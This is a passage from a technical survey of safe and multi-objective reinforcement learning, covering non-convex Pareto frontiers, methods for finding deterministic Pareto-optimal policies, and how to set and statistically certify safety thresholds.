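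Regularising the policy does not by itself stop the multiplier λ from jumping between extremes. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so its minimum is at zero if the policy is safer than required and at the largest allowed λ if the policy is not safe enough. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this "bang-bang" behaviour and note that adding policy entropy does not prevent it. Their method changes the multiplier's objective and finds the best λ by numerical search.

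Other recent work tries to steady the updates directly. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adapts a technique from control engineering and divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not cause abrupt policy changes. Oscillation can get worse when a neural network assigns a separate multiplier to each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the network's generalisation, because updating the multiplier for one state also changes the multipliers for others.

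### Why a measured frontier can look non-convex

When policies are neural networks, researchers can plot only the ones that training has produced. The plotted frontier may have dents or steps even if the true frontier is convex, either because the network cannot represent the missing policies or because training did not find them.

Paternain and colleagues bound the first effect. Suppose that for every policy the network can represent one whose action probabilities differ by at most ε in total in each state. The dual value for the network's policies is then at most

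(B₀ + ΛB) × ε/(1 − γ)

below the true optimum. Here B₀ and B are the largest sizes of the reward and the safety score in one step, and Λ is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter limit. In the workshop example, B₀ = 10, B = 1, Λ = 14 and γ = 0.8, so the bound is 120ε. If ε is 0.01, the loss is at most 1.2 units out of 37.

This bound assumes a very flexible network. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that networks in practice often output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Suppose a robot can steer left round a pillar, which is slow and safe, or right, which is fast and risky. A network that outputs one average angle and a small spread can learn either route, but it cannot take each half the time without hitting the pillar in some runs. Its frontier therefore has a gap, which the robot's owner could fill by choosing one of two trained networks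 at random before each run.

They also show both effects in a grid where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal and avoid the unsafe bridge with probability 99%. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each multiplier, the duality gap practically vanished. When the agent made only one small policy update per multiplier, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. Forcing the agent to act identically across larger blocks of squares widened the gap.

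### Are weighted sums the bottleneck?

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) argue that for stationary randomised policies in discounted problems, the achievable set is convex, so every Pareto point maximises some weighted sum. They therefore consider it a mistake to blame weighted sums for missing parts of the frontier in this setting, as many researchers have. They acknowledge that the result also follows from older work on occupancy measures.

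They attribute the difficulty to the learning algorithms. Most favour deterministic policies, which give only the corners of the frontier. When a point between corners maximises the weighted sum, the neighbouring corners tie with it, so the sum gives the algorithm no reason to choose that point.

Their own example shows how much the argument depends on randomisation. It has two states with two actions each, and a discount factor of 1/2. After either action, the agent is equally likely to be in either state. The rewards they give imply these values for an agent that starts in the first state:

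| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 12.5 | 2 |

Suppose the second objective has λ times the weight of the first. The policy worth (12.5, 2) has the highest weighted sum when λ is below 1, the one worth (6.5, 8) when λ is between 1 and 5, and the one worth (4, 8.5) when λ is above 5. No weight selects (10, 2.5). If the planner may randomise, nothing is lost, because a mixture of the first two policies achieves (10, 4.5). But if the planner must use a deterministic policy, (10, 2.5) is Pareto optimal, because no other deterministic policy dominates it. Lu and colleagues are therefore right about the setting they study, but a weighted sum will never select route B for a robot that must commit to one route.

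The CAPQL algorithm adds an entropy bonus to every objective to make the points between corners easier to find. The bonus rounds the edges of the frontier, so each weight has a single best point and a small change in weight moves that point only slightly. In tests on four simulated robots, with five training runs for each, CAPQL scored higher on average than earlier weighted-sum methods and varied less between runs than the strongest of them. But the bonus also changes the problem. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the largest bonus tested made learning more stable but lowered the final score.

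### Filling gaps with constraints

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, combine weighted sums with limits. Their method, C-MORL, has two stages:

1. It trains several policies, each with a different fixed set of weights.
2. It selects policies next to large gaps in the frontier. From each one, it improves one objective at a time while keeping every other objective above a set fraction, such as 90%, of its current value.

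The second stage repeats as new policies fill the gaps. Liu and colleagues measure the results by hypervolume, the size of the region that the set of policies dominates, relative to a fixed reference point. The table gives the average hypervolume on the continuous tasks, in units that differ by task.

| Task | Objectives | C-MORL | Best other method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 1.39 | 1.26 | 10% |
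| Hopper | 3 | 2.29 | 1.94 | 18% |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 2 | 3.13 | 3.10 | 1% |
| Ant | 3 | 4.09 | 3.82 | 7% |
| Humanoid | 2 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 4% |
| Building heating | 3 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Building heating | 9 | 7.93 | 7.28 | 9% |

C-MORL also had the highest hypervolume on three tasks with discrete actions. The paper claims a lead of up to 35%, but the largest lead in its results is 18% over the best competing method. The 1% lead on the two-objective Ant task is much smaller than the variation between runs.

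These results show that the second stage helps to cover the frontier, but not that the frontier is non-convex. Adding a policy can raise a set's hypervolume even when a lottery between the other policies makes that policy unnecessary. For example, routes A and C have a hypervolume of 1.18, measured from a safety of 0.80 and a reward of 0. Adding B raises it to 1.33, although a lottery between A and C dominates B. An owner using C-MORL would not normally end up with B, because the method in the end chooses the stored policy with the highest weighted sum for the owner's preferences.

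The measured frontier also depended on training time and on the choice of where to extend it. On two-objective Hopper, with six initial policies, doubling the training from 1.5 million to 3 million steps raised the average hypervolume from 1.39 to 1.45, so limited training probably explains part of the apparent frontier at 1.5 million steps. On three-objective Ant, selecting policies near gaps gave a hypervolume of 4.10, compared with 3.91 when selecting at random. None of these benchmarks measures a trade-off between reward and the probability of an accident.

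### What a plot over multipliers can show

Researchers often test several fixed multipliers and compare the return and cost of the resulting policies. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and chooses its settings based on the returns and violation rates. In CarGoal, one of its navigation tasks, no tested value kept enough return to meet the selection rule. This shows how sensitive performance can be to a penalty, but it provides little evidence about the shape of the frontier.

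A sweep over multipliers cannot establish that a frontier is non-convex, however many values it includes. If training works perfectly, each policy maximises its own weighted sum, so no point can lie below a line between two others. A point below such a line, like route B, scores lower than at least one of the other two policies at every λ. If the plot shows such a point, either training failed for that multiplier or the measurements are noisy. A wide gap between points is also inconclusive, because the true frontier may run straight across the gap or dip below it.

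To prove that the frontier is non-convex, researchers would have to train policies for safety levels inside the gap and show that no permitted policy reaches the line. Exact methods can do this in small models, but training more neural networks can only raise the lower bound on achievable reward. Neither the C-MORL results nor this multiplier sweep establishes non-convexity.

The same reasoning applies to language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model to score a response's helpfulness and another to score its harmfulness, then uses a learned multiplier to maximise helpfulness under a limit on harm. If both axes of a plot show expected scores, a developer could reach any point on the line between two trained models by choosing one of them at random for each conversation. A dent between them would then show a shortcoming of the single models that training produced, which the developer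 could overcome by randomising in this way.

The choice of scale can also make the frontier non-convex. Elo ratings convert the probability of winning a comparison into points. Suppose one model beats a reference model 90% of the time on helpfulness and 50% on harmlessness, and a second model beats it 50% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness. A mixture that chooses between them with a fair coin wins 70% of the time on both, which is halfway between the two models in win rates. In Elo points relative to the reference, the models are at (382, 0) and (0, 382), and the mixture is at (147, 147), well below the midpoint of (191, 191).

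## How are policies on a non-convex frontier found?

A planner can find unsupported policies such as route B by working with limits instead of weights. The simplest method is to find the highest reward at one safety threshold, then raise the threshold to just above the safety of the resulting policy and solve again. For a delivery robot that must commit to one route, this takes four steps:

1. With no threshold, the best route is C, which has a safety of 0.90.
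2. With a threshold just above 0.90, the best route is B, which has a safety of 0.95.
3. With a threshold just above 0.95, the best route is A, which has a safety of 0.99.
4. With a threshold just above 0.99, no route qualifies, so the frontier is complete.

In practice, "just above" means adding a small step, such as 0.001. The planner can then miss a policy only if it is less than one step safer than a policy already on the list. If two policies have the same reward, the solver may return the less safe one, so the planner should remove dominated policies at the end.

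Without such ties, finding a frontier of N policies takes N + 1 solutions. For the three risky jobs, seven of the eight deterministic policies are Pareto optimal, so the method needs eight solutions and saves no work over checking every policy. It saves work when only a small share of the policies are on the frontier, or when the owner only cares about a few thresholds.

### Forcing one action per state

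For deterministic policies, each of these solutions is an NP-hard problem. The mixed-integer approach of Dolgov and Durfee makes it accessible to standard optimisation software. The planner starts from the linear program over occupancy measures and adds a variable b(s, a) for each state and action, which is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. For a discounted problem with costs c(s, a) and a cost limit B, the program can be written as:

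maximise Σ r(s, a) m(s, a), subject to

- the flow equations, with every m(s, a) ≥ 0;
- Σ c(s, a) m(s, a) ≤ B;
- m(s, a) ≤ b(s, a)/(1 − γ) for every state and action;
- Σₐ b(s, a) = 1 for every state;
- every b(s, a) is 0 or 1.

If b(s, a) is 0, the third constraint forces the frequency of action a in state s to 0. If b(s, a) is 1, the constraint has no effect, because the frequencies sum to 1/(1 − γ). Exactly one action in each state can therefore have a positive frequency.

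In the workshop example, the robot drives fast or carefully each day, and the owner allows at most 0.5 expected discounted workshop days. A solver first lets the b variables take fractional values. The new constraints then exclude nothing, so the solver finds the randomised optimum of 37, which is an upper bound on the best deterministic reward. It then splits the problem in two by fixing b for driving fast. If this b is 1, the robot has 0.83 expected discounted workshop days, which exceeds the limit. If it is 0, the robot always drives carefully and earns 30, which is the best deterministic reward.

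With ten states and three actions, the program has 30 such variables, and in the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of variables. McMahan therefore classifies the method as exact but inefficient, while Röpke and colleagues describe it as effective in practice.

Dolgov and Durfee designed their method for problems in which rewards and costs have different discount factors. These problems need a separate table of frequencies for each discount factor, but the planner can use the same b variables in all the tables so that they describe the same policy. Stationary randomised policies are harder to handle this way because their tables would have to agree on the ratio m(s, a)/Σₐ′ m(s, a′) in every state, and that condition is not linear.

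In *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) approximate the frontier for stationary deterministic policies by solving several mixed-integer programs. They also consider deterministic policies with a memory limit that the user sets in advance. For the workshop robot, one bit of memory that records whether it has broken down before is enough to reach the randomised optimum.

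### Minimising cost for a required reward

To find the cheapest deterministic policy that earns a required reward, McMahan's approximation scheme adds the requirement to the state. When the agent takes action a in state s with a requirement of v, it also sets a requirement v(s′) for each possible next state s′, such that

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

Suppose the robot needs a reward of 22 from the three risky jobs. If it takes job 1, it needs another 16 from jobs 2 and 3, so it has to take both, for a total damage of 6. If it skips job 1, it needs all 22 from jobs 2 and 3, and the total damage is 5. The lowest damage is therefore 5.

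When an action has a random result, the agent can divide its reward requirement unevenly among the possible next states. Suppose it needs an expected reward of 5, and its action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The agent can earn a reward of 10 in either state, at a cost of 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Requiring 10 from the first state and nothing from the second gives an expected cost of 0.5, while the opposite choice gives 1.5.

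With 100 levels of requirement and five possible next states, there are 10 billion ways to divide the reward. McMahan's method sets the requirements one state at a time and keeps track only of the total reward secured so far. It rounds these totals down, as well as the requirements themselves, so that many cases become identical. If H is the number of steps and S is the number of states, a grid with spacing

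δ = ε/(H(S + 1) + 1)

keeps the total loss of reward below ε. The grid must be this fine because rounding errors build up over both the steps and the next states.

The stored costs do not depend on the owner's limit, so one run gives an approximation of the whole staircase.

The running time is on the order of H⁷S⁵A r³/ε³, where A is the number of actions and r is the largest reward in one step. Even a small problem with 10 steps, 20 states, 3 actions, rewards of at most 1 and ε = 0.1 takes about 10¹⁷ operations. McMahan mentions a quadratically faster variant that rounds differences instead of sums, and leaves open whether a faster scheme exists. When rewards are non-negative, a second version spaces the grid geometrically and guarantees at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best reward. Its running time depends on the logarithm of the largest reward.

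### Scoring by the largest shortfall

An owner with no particular threshold in mind can still use a score, provided it is not a weighted sum. A Chebyshev score takes a policy's shortfall from an ideal point on each objective, multiplies each by a weight, and keeps the largest result. The policy with the lowest score is best.

The ideal point combines the best value of each objective, though there may be no single policy that achieves both. For the three routes, the ideal point has a safety of 0.99 and a reward of 10. Dividing a route's shortfall in each objective by that objective's range, 0.09 for safety and 8 for reward, puts the two shortfalls on a common scale.

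| Route | Safety shortfall | Reward shortfall | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.444 | 0.625 | 1.069 | 0.625 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Route B has the worst sum but the best (lowest) Chebyshev score, because it does not do very badly on either objective. Route A has the best score if the owner gives safety more than 2.25 times the weight of reward, and route C has the best score if safety has less than 0.625 times the weight of reward. In general, every Pareto point has the lowest Chebyshev score for some choice of weights.

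A Pareto point can have the same score as a policy that it dominates. For example, a fourth route with a safety of 0.94 and a reward of 5 would also score 0.625, although B is safer and earns as much. The augmented Chebyshev score breaks such ties by adding a small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls.

If lotteries are allowed, route B loses again, because an even lottery between A and C has a scaled shortfall of 0.5 on each objective and so scores 0.5. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an efficient learning algorithm, TchRL, for randomised policies. It rewrites the score in a form that is easier to optimise, and trains an auxiliary policy for each objective to estimate the ideal point. The paper leaves efficient algorithms for deterministic policies as an open question.

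### Why the usual recursion fails

Ordinary value iteration stores one best continuation for each state. This works for a weighted sum because rewards already collected add the same amount to every continuation. With a Chebyshev score, earlier rewards can change which continuation is best.

Röpke and colleagues describe an agent with a single state and two actions. It can collect a package, which is worth 3 on the first objective, or deliver one, which is worth 3 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, always collecting gives (30, 0), always delivering gives (0, 30), and alternating gives about (15.8, 14.2). If the objectives are weighted equally, the largest shortfall from the ideal point (30, 30) on either objective is 30 for the first two policies and 15.8 for alternating. But alternating requires different actions in the same state, so a policy that assigns one action to each state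 cannot do it.

Adding the rewards collected so far to the state solves this problem when nothing is random, but it may not when there are random events, because the score applies to averages over all runs. Suppose half of all runs yield (0, 10) whatever the agent does, and the other half reach a state where the agent picks (10, 0) or (6, 2). Picking (10, 0) gives an average of (5, 5), and picking (6, 2) gives (3, 6). The ideal point is (5, 6), so the largest shortfall is 1 for (10, 0) and 2 for (6, 2), which makes (10, 0) the better choice. An agent that looks only at its own run compares (10, 0) and (6, 2) directly with the ideal point, finds largest shortfalls of 6 and 4, and picks (6, 2).

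Peng, Tian and Fain study the related problem of maximising the expected score of individual runs. They extend the Bellman equation to account for the time and the rewards collected so far. Their problem does not fit an owner who wants a safety probability of 0.95, because any single run is either safe or unsafe.

Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia (2026), in *Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose a Bellman operator based on Chebyshev scores that takes the owner's preference as an input, so both the value estimates and the best action in a given state can vary with the preference. They prove that the estimates form an upper bound on the true frontier and converge monotonically to a set that covers it. They then extract a deterministic policy for any given preference and guarantee that it is approximately Pareto optimal. This addresses the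 case that *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* left open, although convergence alone does not make the computation fast.

### Searching one region at a time

Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), by Röpke and colleagues, finds the frontier by repeatedly ruling out regions that cannot contain an undiscovered part of it. It needs a solver that takes a reference point and either returns a Pareto-optimal policy that beats that point on every objective or reports that none exists.

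For the three routes, the search runs as follows:

1. Maximising each objective separately gives routes A and C. Any other Pareto point must have a safety between 0.90 and 0.99 and a reward between 2 and 10.
2. The planner takes the lower corner of this box, (0.90, 2), as the reference point. The solver returns route B, at (0.95, 5).
3. The planner excludes everything that B dominates. It also excludes everything better than B on both objectives, since B would not be Pareto optimal if such a policy existed. Two smaller boxes remain, one between B and C and the other between A and B.
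4. The box between B and C is larger, so the planner searches it first, with (0.90, 5) as the reference point. No route beats this point on both objectives, so the planner excludes the box.
5. The same happens in the other box, with (0.95, 2) as the reference point, and the search ends.

The owner can stop at any time and use the upper corners of the remaining boxes to bound how far any missing policy can be from the nearest one on the list. If distance is the larger of the differences on the two scaled objectives, this bound is 1 at the start, 0.556 after the solver finds B, 0.375 after the planner closes the first box, and 0 at the end.

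Röpke and colleagues prove that, with a reliable solver, IPRO reaches any positive tolerance τ after finitely many rounds. If the range of each objective is k times τ, IPRO needs at most k² − (k − 1)² rounds for two objectives, which is 19 for k = 10 and 199 for k = 100. With k = 10, the limit rises to 271 for three objectives and 3,439 for four.

The method works with any class of policies for which the planner has a solver. For example, the solver can treat the reference point as a set of lower limits, raised slightly by the tolerance, and maximise the sum of the objectives. For randomised policies in a known finite model, this problem is a linear program, and the whole search takes polynomial time when the number of objectives is fixed. For stationary deterministic policies, a mixed-integer program can solve it.

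Röpke and colleagues focus on deterministic policies with memory, for which they train neural networks with the standard learning algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO. The networks receive the rewards collected so far and the reference point as inputs, and learn to maximise an augmented Chebyshev score measured upward from the reference point. Training may fail to find a policy that exists, in which case IPRO wrongly excludes a region. IPRO corrects this error only if it later finds a policy in that region.

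They tested IPRO on three tasks, with five runs each:

- Deep Sea Treasure has two objectives. A submarine looks for treasure while saving fuel, and some of the Pareto points are unsupported.
- Minecart has three objectives. A cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, and its designers intended the frontier to be convex.
- MO-Reacher has four objectives, which are to get close to each of four balls. Its frontier is mostly convex.

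GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning rely on weighted sums. Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) can find unsupported policies but are designed for tasks without random transitions. The table gives the average distance from each method's final frontier to the Pareto point farthest from it. Lower is better, and the units differ by task.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
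| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The weighted-sum methods do worst on Deep Sea Treasure, as expected for a frontier with unsupported points, and best on Minecart, where weighted sums should be enough. IPRO's results depend heavily on the learning algorithm. On MO-Reacher, it has the lowest error with A2C but does worse than both weighted-sum methods with DQN. The true frontiers were unknown in practice, so Röpke and colleagues used the best points that any of the tested methods found, which means the comparison doesn't penalize methods for a policy that all of them missed.

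IPRO learns one policy per round, so it tends to need more training data than methods that learn many at once. On Deep Sea Treasure, PCN also found the complete frontier in most runs and used fewer samples, but it is not guaranteed to find the complete frontier.

### Keeping every undominated value

Dynamic programming can find all the policies together if it stores a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single number. White described this approach for discounted MDPs in 1982. One update for state s works as follows:

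1. For each action, choose one stored vector for every possible next state.
2. Average these vectors by their probabilities, multiply by the discount factor, and add the immediate rewards.
3. Repeat for every action and every combination of stored vectors.
4. Discard the dominated results and store the rest.

Discarding dominated vectors is safe because replacing a continuation with one that dominates it never makes the whole policy worse. The method avoids the difficulty with Chebyshev scores because it chooses between trade-offs only at the end. To carry out a policy, the agent remembers which vector it is following and switches to the corresponding vector at each next state. The algorithm of Ohlmann and colleagues for nested requirements works similarly, with sets of counters in place of rewards.

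The planner works backwards through the three risky jobs, storing pairs of reward and damage. Before job 3, it stores (0, 0) and (12, 3). Before job 2, it stores (0, 0), (10, 2), (12, 3) and (22, 5). Before job 1, there are eight pairs, but (16, 3) dominates (12, 3), which leaves seven.

These sets can double with every decision. Suppose the first of 20 jobs has a reward and a damage of 1, and both double with each job after it. Every combination of jobs has a different total damage and a total reward equal to that damage, so none dominates another, and the planner ends up with 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, pairs. Random transitions add more computation. If an action can lead to three states with seven vectors each, the planner has to check 7³, or 343, combinations for that action alone.

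In problems with no final step, the sets may keep growing forever. In the package example, an agent that plans 20 steps ahead has 2²⁰ possible schedules, and each gives a different undominated pair.

Restricting the planner to stationary policies makes the frontier finite but complicates the updates. A stored vector may rely on one action at the first visit to a state and another at a later visit, so the planner must check that the actions agree. Delgrange and colleagues mention an earlier value-iteration method for stationary deterministic policies that handles only small MDPs in which every transition probability is 0 or 1. *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons*, by d'Almeida and Mossé, extends table-based methods from episodic problems to endless ones and covers both stationary and non-stationary policies. Its framework detects cycles to calculate the returns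 of endless policies reliably, and it prevents vectors from wrongly eliminating others.

Another way to limit the growth is to divide the model. In *CHiPS*, Hentges, Budd and colleagues plan missions for a mobile robot by grouping states into smaller problems and computing a set of Pareto-optimal policies for each. A higher-level planner then chooses the order of the smaller problems and the policy for each. This makes larger missions manageable but only approximates the full frontier.

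### Approximate frontiers

A planner can also keep the sets small by storing only one vector from each group of similar ones. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed in 2000 that, for a wide class of problems with a fixed number of objectives, a list of polynomial length is enough to approximate the frontier within a factor of 1 + ε on every objective. Etessami and colleagues compute this kind of approximation.

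To build the list for the 20 doubling jobs, the planner can divide the possible rewards, from 1 to 1,048,575, into about 146 bands, each with an upper end 10% above its lower end. In each band, the planner keeps only the policy with the least damage. For every policy in the full set, the list contains one that causes no more damage and earns at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the reward. Because only the rewards are approximated, if a policy meets a damage limit, so does its replacement on the list.

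The planner still has to find the short list without first computing the long one. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that this takes polynomial time exactly when the planner can efficiently solve a simpler problem. Given a target, it must either find a solution that meets the target or establish that no solution beats it by a factor of 1 + ε on every objective. The solver in IPRO has a similar task, but its tolerance is a fixed amount instead of a factor.

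The planner can also thin out the sets during dynamic programming, but the errors then compound at each step. To stay within 10% after 20 jobs, the error at each step can be at most about 0.48%, which requires about 2,900 bands instead of 146, still far fewer than a million pairs.

### Sampling plans for a robot under attack

When positions and speeds are continuous, a planner cannot list the states at all. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Planning Against Adversaries* builds a tree of randomly chosen plans and trades expected cost against the probability of failure. Each node of the tree stores a group of simulated runs, including the positions of the robot and its adversaries. The basic planner, SMO-RRT, repeats these steps:

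1. It picks a node, a random feedback controller and a random length of time.
2. It continues the node's surviving runs with that controller and removes any run that becomes unsafe.
3. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the failure probability from the number of failed runs, and discards the plan if the bound is above the limit.
4. Otherwise, it adds a new node with the estimated risk and cost.

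The planner simulates the controller because the robot can react to an adversary during the run. Planners that fix every movement in advance leave out these reactions and overestimate the risk. The planner also averages cost over surviving runs only, so that runs that fail early do not lower a plan's average.

A second version, SMO-SST, keeps only an approximate Pareto set of nodes in each small area. The paper proves that if some plan stays below the risk limit by some margin, the probability that SMO-RRT finds a plan within the limit approaches 1 as the search continues. SMO-SST lacks this guarantee because it compares nodes by the robot's expected position and ignores where the adversaries are.

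In the tests, a simulated vehicle crossed an area with eight fixed installations that could fire homing projectiles at it. Each planner had 200,000 iterations and used 256 simulated runs per plan, and plans could have a failure probability of up to 0.5. The table gives averages over ten trials.

| Result | SMO-RRT | SMO-SST |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 17.9 | 51.7 |
| Lowest failure probability | 0.32 | 0.14 |
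| Lowest cost | 171 | 113 |
| Iterations to the first acceptable plan | 6,610 | 8,040 |

SMO-SST took longer to find its first plan but found a much better frontier. The paper compares the planners only with each other because existing methods for limiting risk assume simpler dynamics and noise.

The confidence bound limits what the planner can certify. Even if none of the 256 runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 1.2%, and certifying a risk below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. The bound is also valid only for a single plan chosen in advance. A planner that tests thousands of plans and keeps those that look best will favour plans that did well in simulation by chance. The paper therefore evaluates its final plans again with 1,000 new runs.

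## How should a policy be chosen when the frontier has jumps?

On a frontier with jumps, a small change in the required safety can halve the reward or leave it unchanged. If the delivery robot must commit to one route, raising the safety threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 cuts the best reward from 10 to 5. If its owner may use lotteries, the same change lowers the best reward by 0.89. Raising the threshold from 0.91 to 0.95 does not change the best reward for a single route, but lowers it by another 3.56 with lotteries.

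An owner who asks for a safety of 0.91 therefore gets route B, which has 0.95. The extra four percentage points are useful, but this owner might have preferred route C, with 0.90. An owner who asks for 0.96 can't use route B because it falls short by one percentage point. Neither owner could have predicted this without computing the frontier.

Comparing policies one step at a time can also lead to the wrong choice. Moving from C to B gives up 5 units of reward per trip and prevents 0.05 accidents, or 100 units per accident prevented. Moving from B to A gives up 3 units and prevents 0.04 accidents, or 75 units per accident. An owner willing to give up at most 90 units to prevent an accident would reject the move to B and stay at C. But after subtracting 90 units per accident, A is worth 1.1 and C is worth 1.0, so the owner should have chosen A. This cannot happen on a convex frontier, where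 each further accident prevented reduces reward by at least as much as the one before.

The owner should also check that a jump is real. For example, the steps that Ohlmann and colleagues plot for nested requirements are certified lower bounds, and more computation might raise them.

### Setting the threshold before or after seeing the frontier

Safety engineers disagree about whether to fix a limit before analysing the options. The lecture slides *Risk acceptance criteria* (Haugen and Rausand) cite the Norwegian standard NS 5814, which requires organisations to set their criteria before they conduct a risk analysis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives one reason to set a limit in advance, which is that doing so may prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable.

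This temptation is strongest just above a jump. An owner who had intended to require a safety level of 0.91 may see that giving up one percentage point doubles the reward on the single-route frontier. With lotteries, the same reduction raises the reward by less than a tenth.

Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, argue against predefined limits. The Norwegian offshore industry had used such limits for more than 20 years, and Aven and Vinnem believe it could do better by looking at cost-effectiveness in a wide sense. The single-route frontier illustrates their point, since someone who sets a limit of 0.91 in advance would not learn from it that 0.95 is available for the same loss of reward.

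Inspecting the frontier first also fits how many researchers describe its purpose. Röpke and colleagues see it as a set of candidates from which decision-makers select the policy they prefer. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) reviews tools for making that selection, including ways to plot the candidates, find patterns among them and explore uncertainty. However, *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (2026) argues that a Pareto frontier only removes dominated options, and that choosing among the rest requires measuring what the people involved want.

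Many regulators combine a fixed limit with case-by-case judgement. Under the British principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit and others are low enough to need no further action. Between these levels, operators must consider further safety measures. In the UK nuclear industry, according to Koessler and colleagues, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The Danish Working Environment Authority similarly expects offshore operators to set criteria at least as strict as those in the law or recognised standards.

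The robot's owner could do the same by committing to a minimum safety of 0.91 before seeing the frontier, with the right to raise it later but not to lower it. The owner can then see from the frontier that requiring 0.95 would not reduce the reward any further, and raise the minimum to that level. This prevents someone from later replacing B with a route whose safety is only 0.92 without asking permission.

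Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed limit may also give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. With a limit of 0.90, changing the estimate for route C from 0.899 to 0.901 gives a single-route robot 5 more units of reward.

### When tests cannot place a policy on one side of a jump

Suppose engineers test a route 900 times and its true safety is 0.90. The standard error of their estimate is

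√(0.90 × 0.10 / 900) = 0.01,

so the estimate will usually fall between 0.88 and 0.92. If the limit is 0.90, these tests cannot settle whether the route meets it.

One remedy is to accept a policy only if a confidence bound meets the limit. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose this for policies that a company buys from a vendor and can test only from the outside. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure probability p that solves

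P(at most k failures in N trials, if each fails with probability p) = δ,

where k is the observed number of failures and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The company deploys the policy only if this bound is no higher than the failure probability it is willing to accept.

With 900 trials, 95% confidence and a 10% failure limit, a route passes if it fails at most 74 times, an observed safety of at least about 0.918. The table compares this rule with requiring an observed safety of at least 0.90.

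| True safety | Chance of passing on observed safety | Chance of passing on the confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 18% | Under 1% |
| 0.90 | 53% | 4% |
| 0.92 | 99% | 63% |
| 0.93 | Almost 100% | 93% |

The confidence bound rejects nearly all unsafe routes, but it also rejects more than a third of those with a true safety of 0.92. On a staircase frontier, wrongly rejecting a route can reduce the owner's reward by a whole step.

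GS and colleagues choose an exact bound because the usual normal approximation is unreliable for probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, if a robot completes 20 trials without a failure, the approximation gives a standard error of zero, as if the robot could never fail. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives the exact 95% upper bound on the failure probability as 13.9%. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends Clopper–Pearson as a safe default for yes-or-no outcomes.

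A policy that is much safer than required takes fewer trials to certify. Route B needs fewer than 300 trials to have an 80% chance of passing a limit of 0.91 at 95% confidence, while a route with a true safety of 0.92 needs about 5,000.

The owner can also plan for slightly more safety than required, in case the model is wrong. On a staircase, the effect of this margin on reward depends on where the threshold lies. If the owner requires 0.92 and plans for 0.94, the margin doesn't reduce reward, because B meets both. If the owner requires 0.94 and plans for 0.96, it reduces reward by 3 units. With lotteries, a margin of 0.02 reduces reward by 1.78 units at either threshold.

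Lotteries also make the reward less sensitive to errors in the model. Suppose the true safety of route C is 0.89. With a limit of 0.90, a robot limited to one route must switch from C to B and loses 5 units. A robot that uses a lottery to meet a limit of 0.95 only has to reduce the probability of C from 4/9 to 0.4, which lowers the reward from 5.56 to 5.2.

When several policies are on the shortlist, fresh tests again guard against lucky results. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) combines such tests with confidence bounds that hold simultaneously with at least 95% probability, then picks the passing policy that needs the least communication. The robot's owner could use the same method but pick the passing route with the highest reward. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among three routes lowers the number of failures allowed in 900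 trials from 74 to 70.

Telling apart two policies with success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per policy, according to *Physical AI*, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces this number with a sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Engineers need a test designed for early stopping, because repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence bound until it passes raises the error rate above the stated level.

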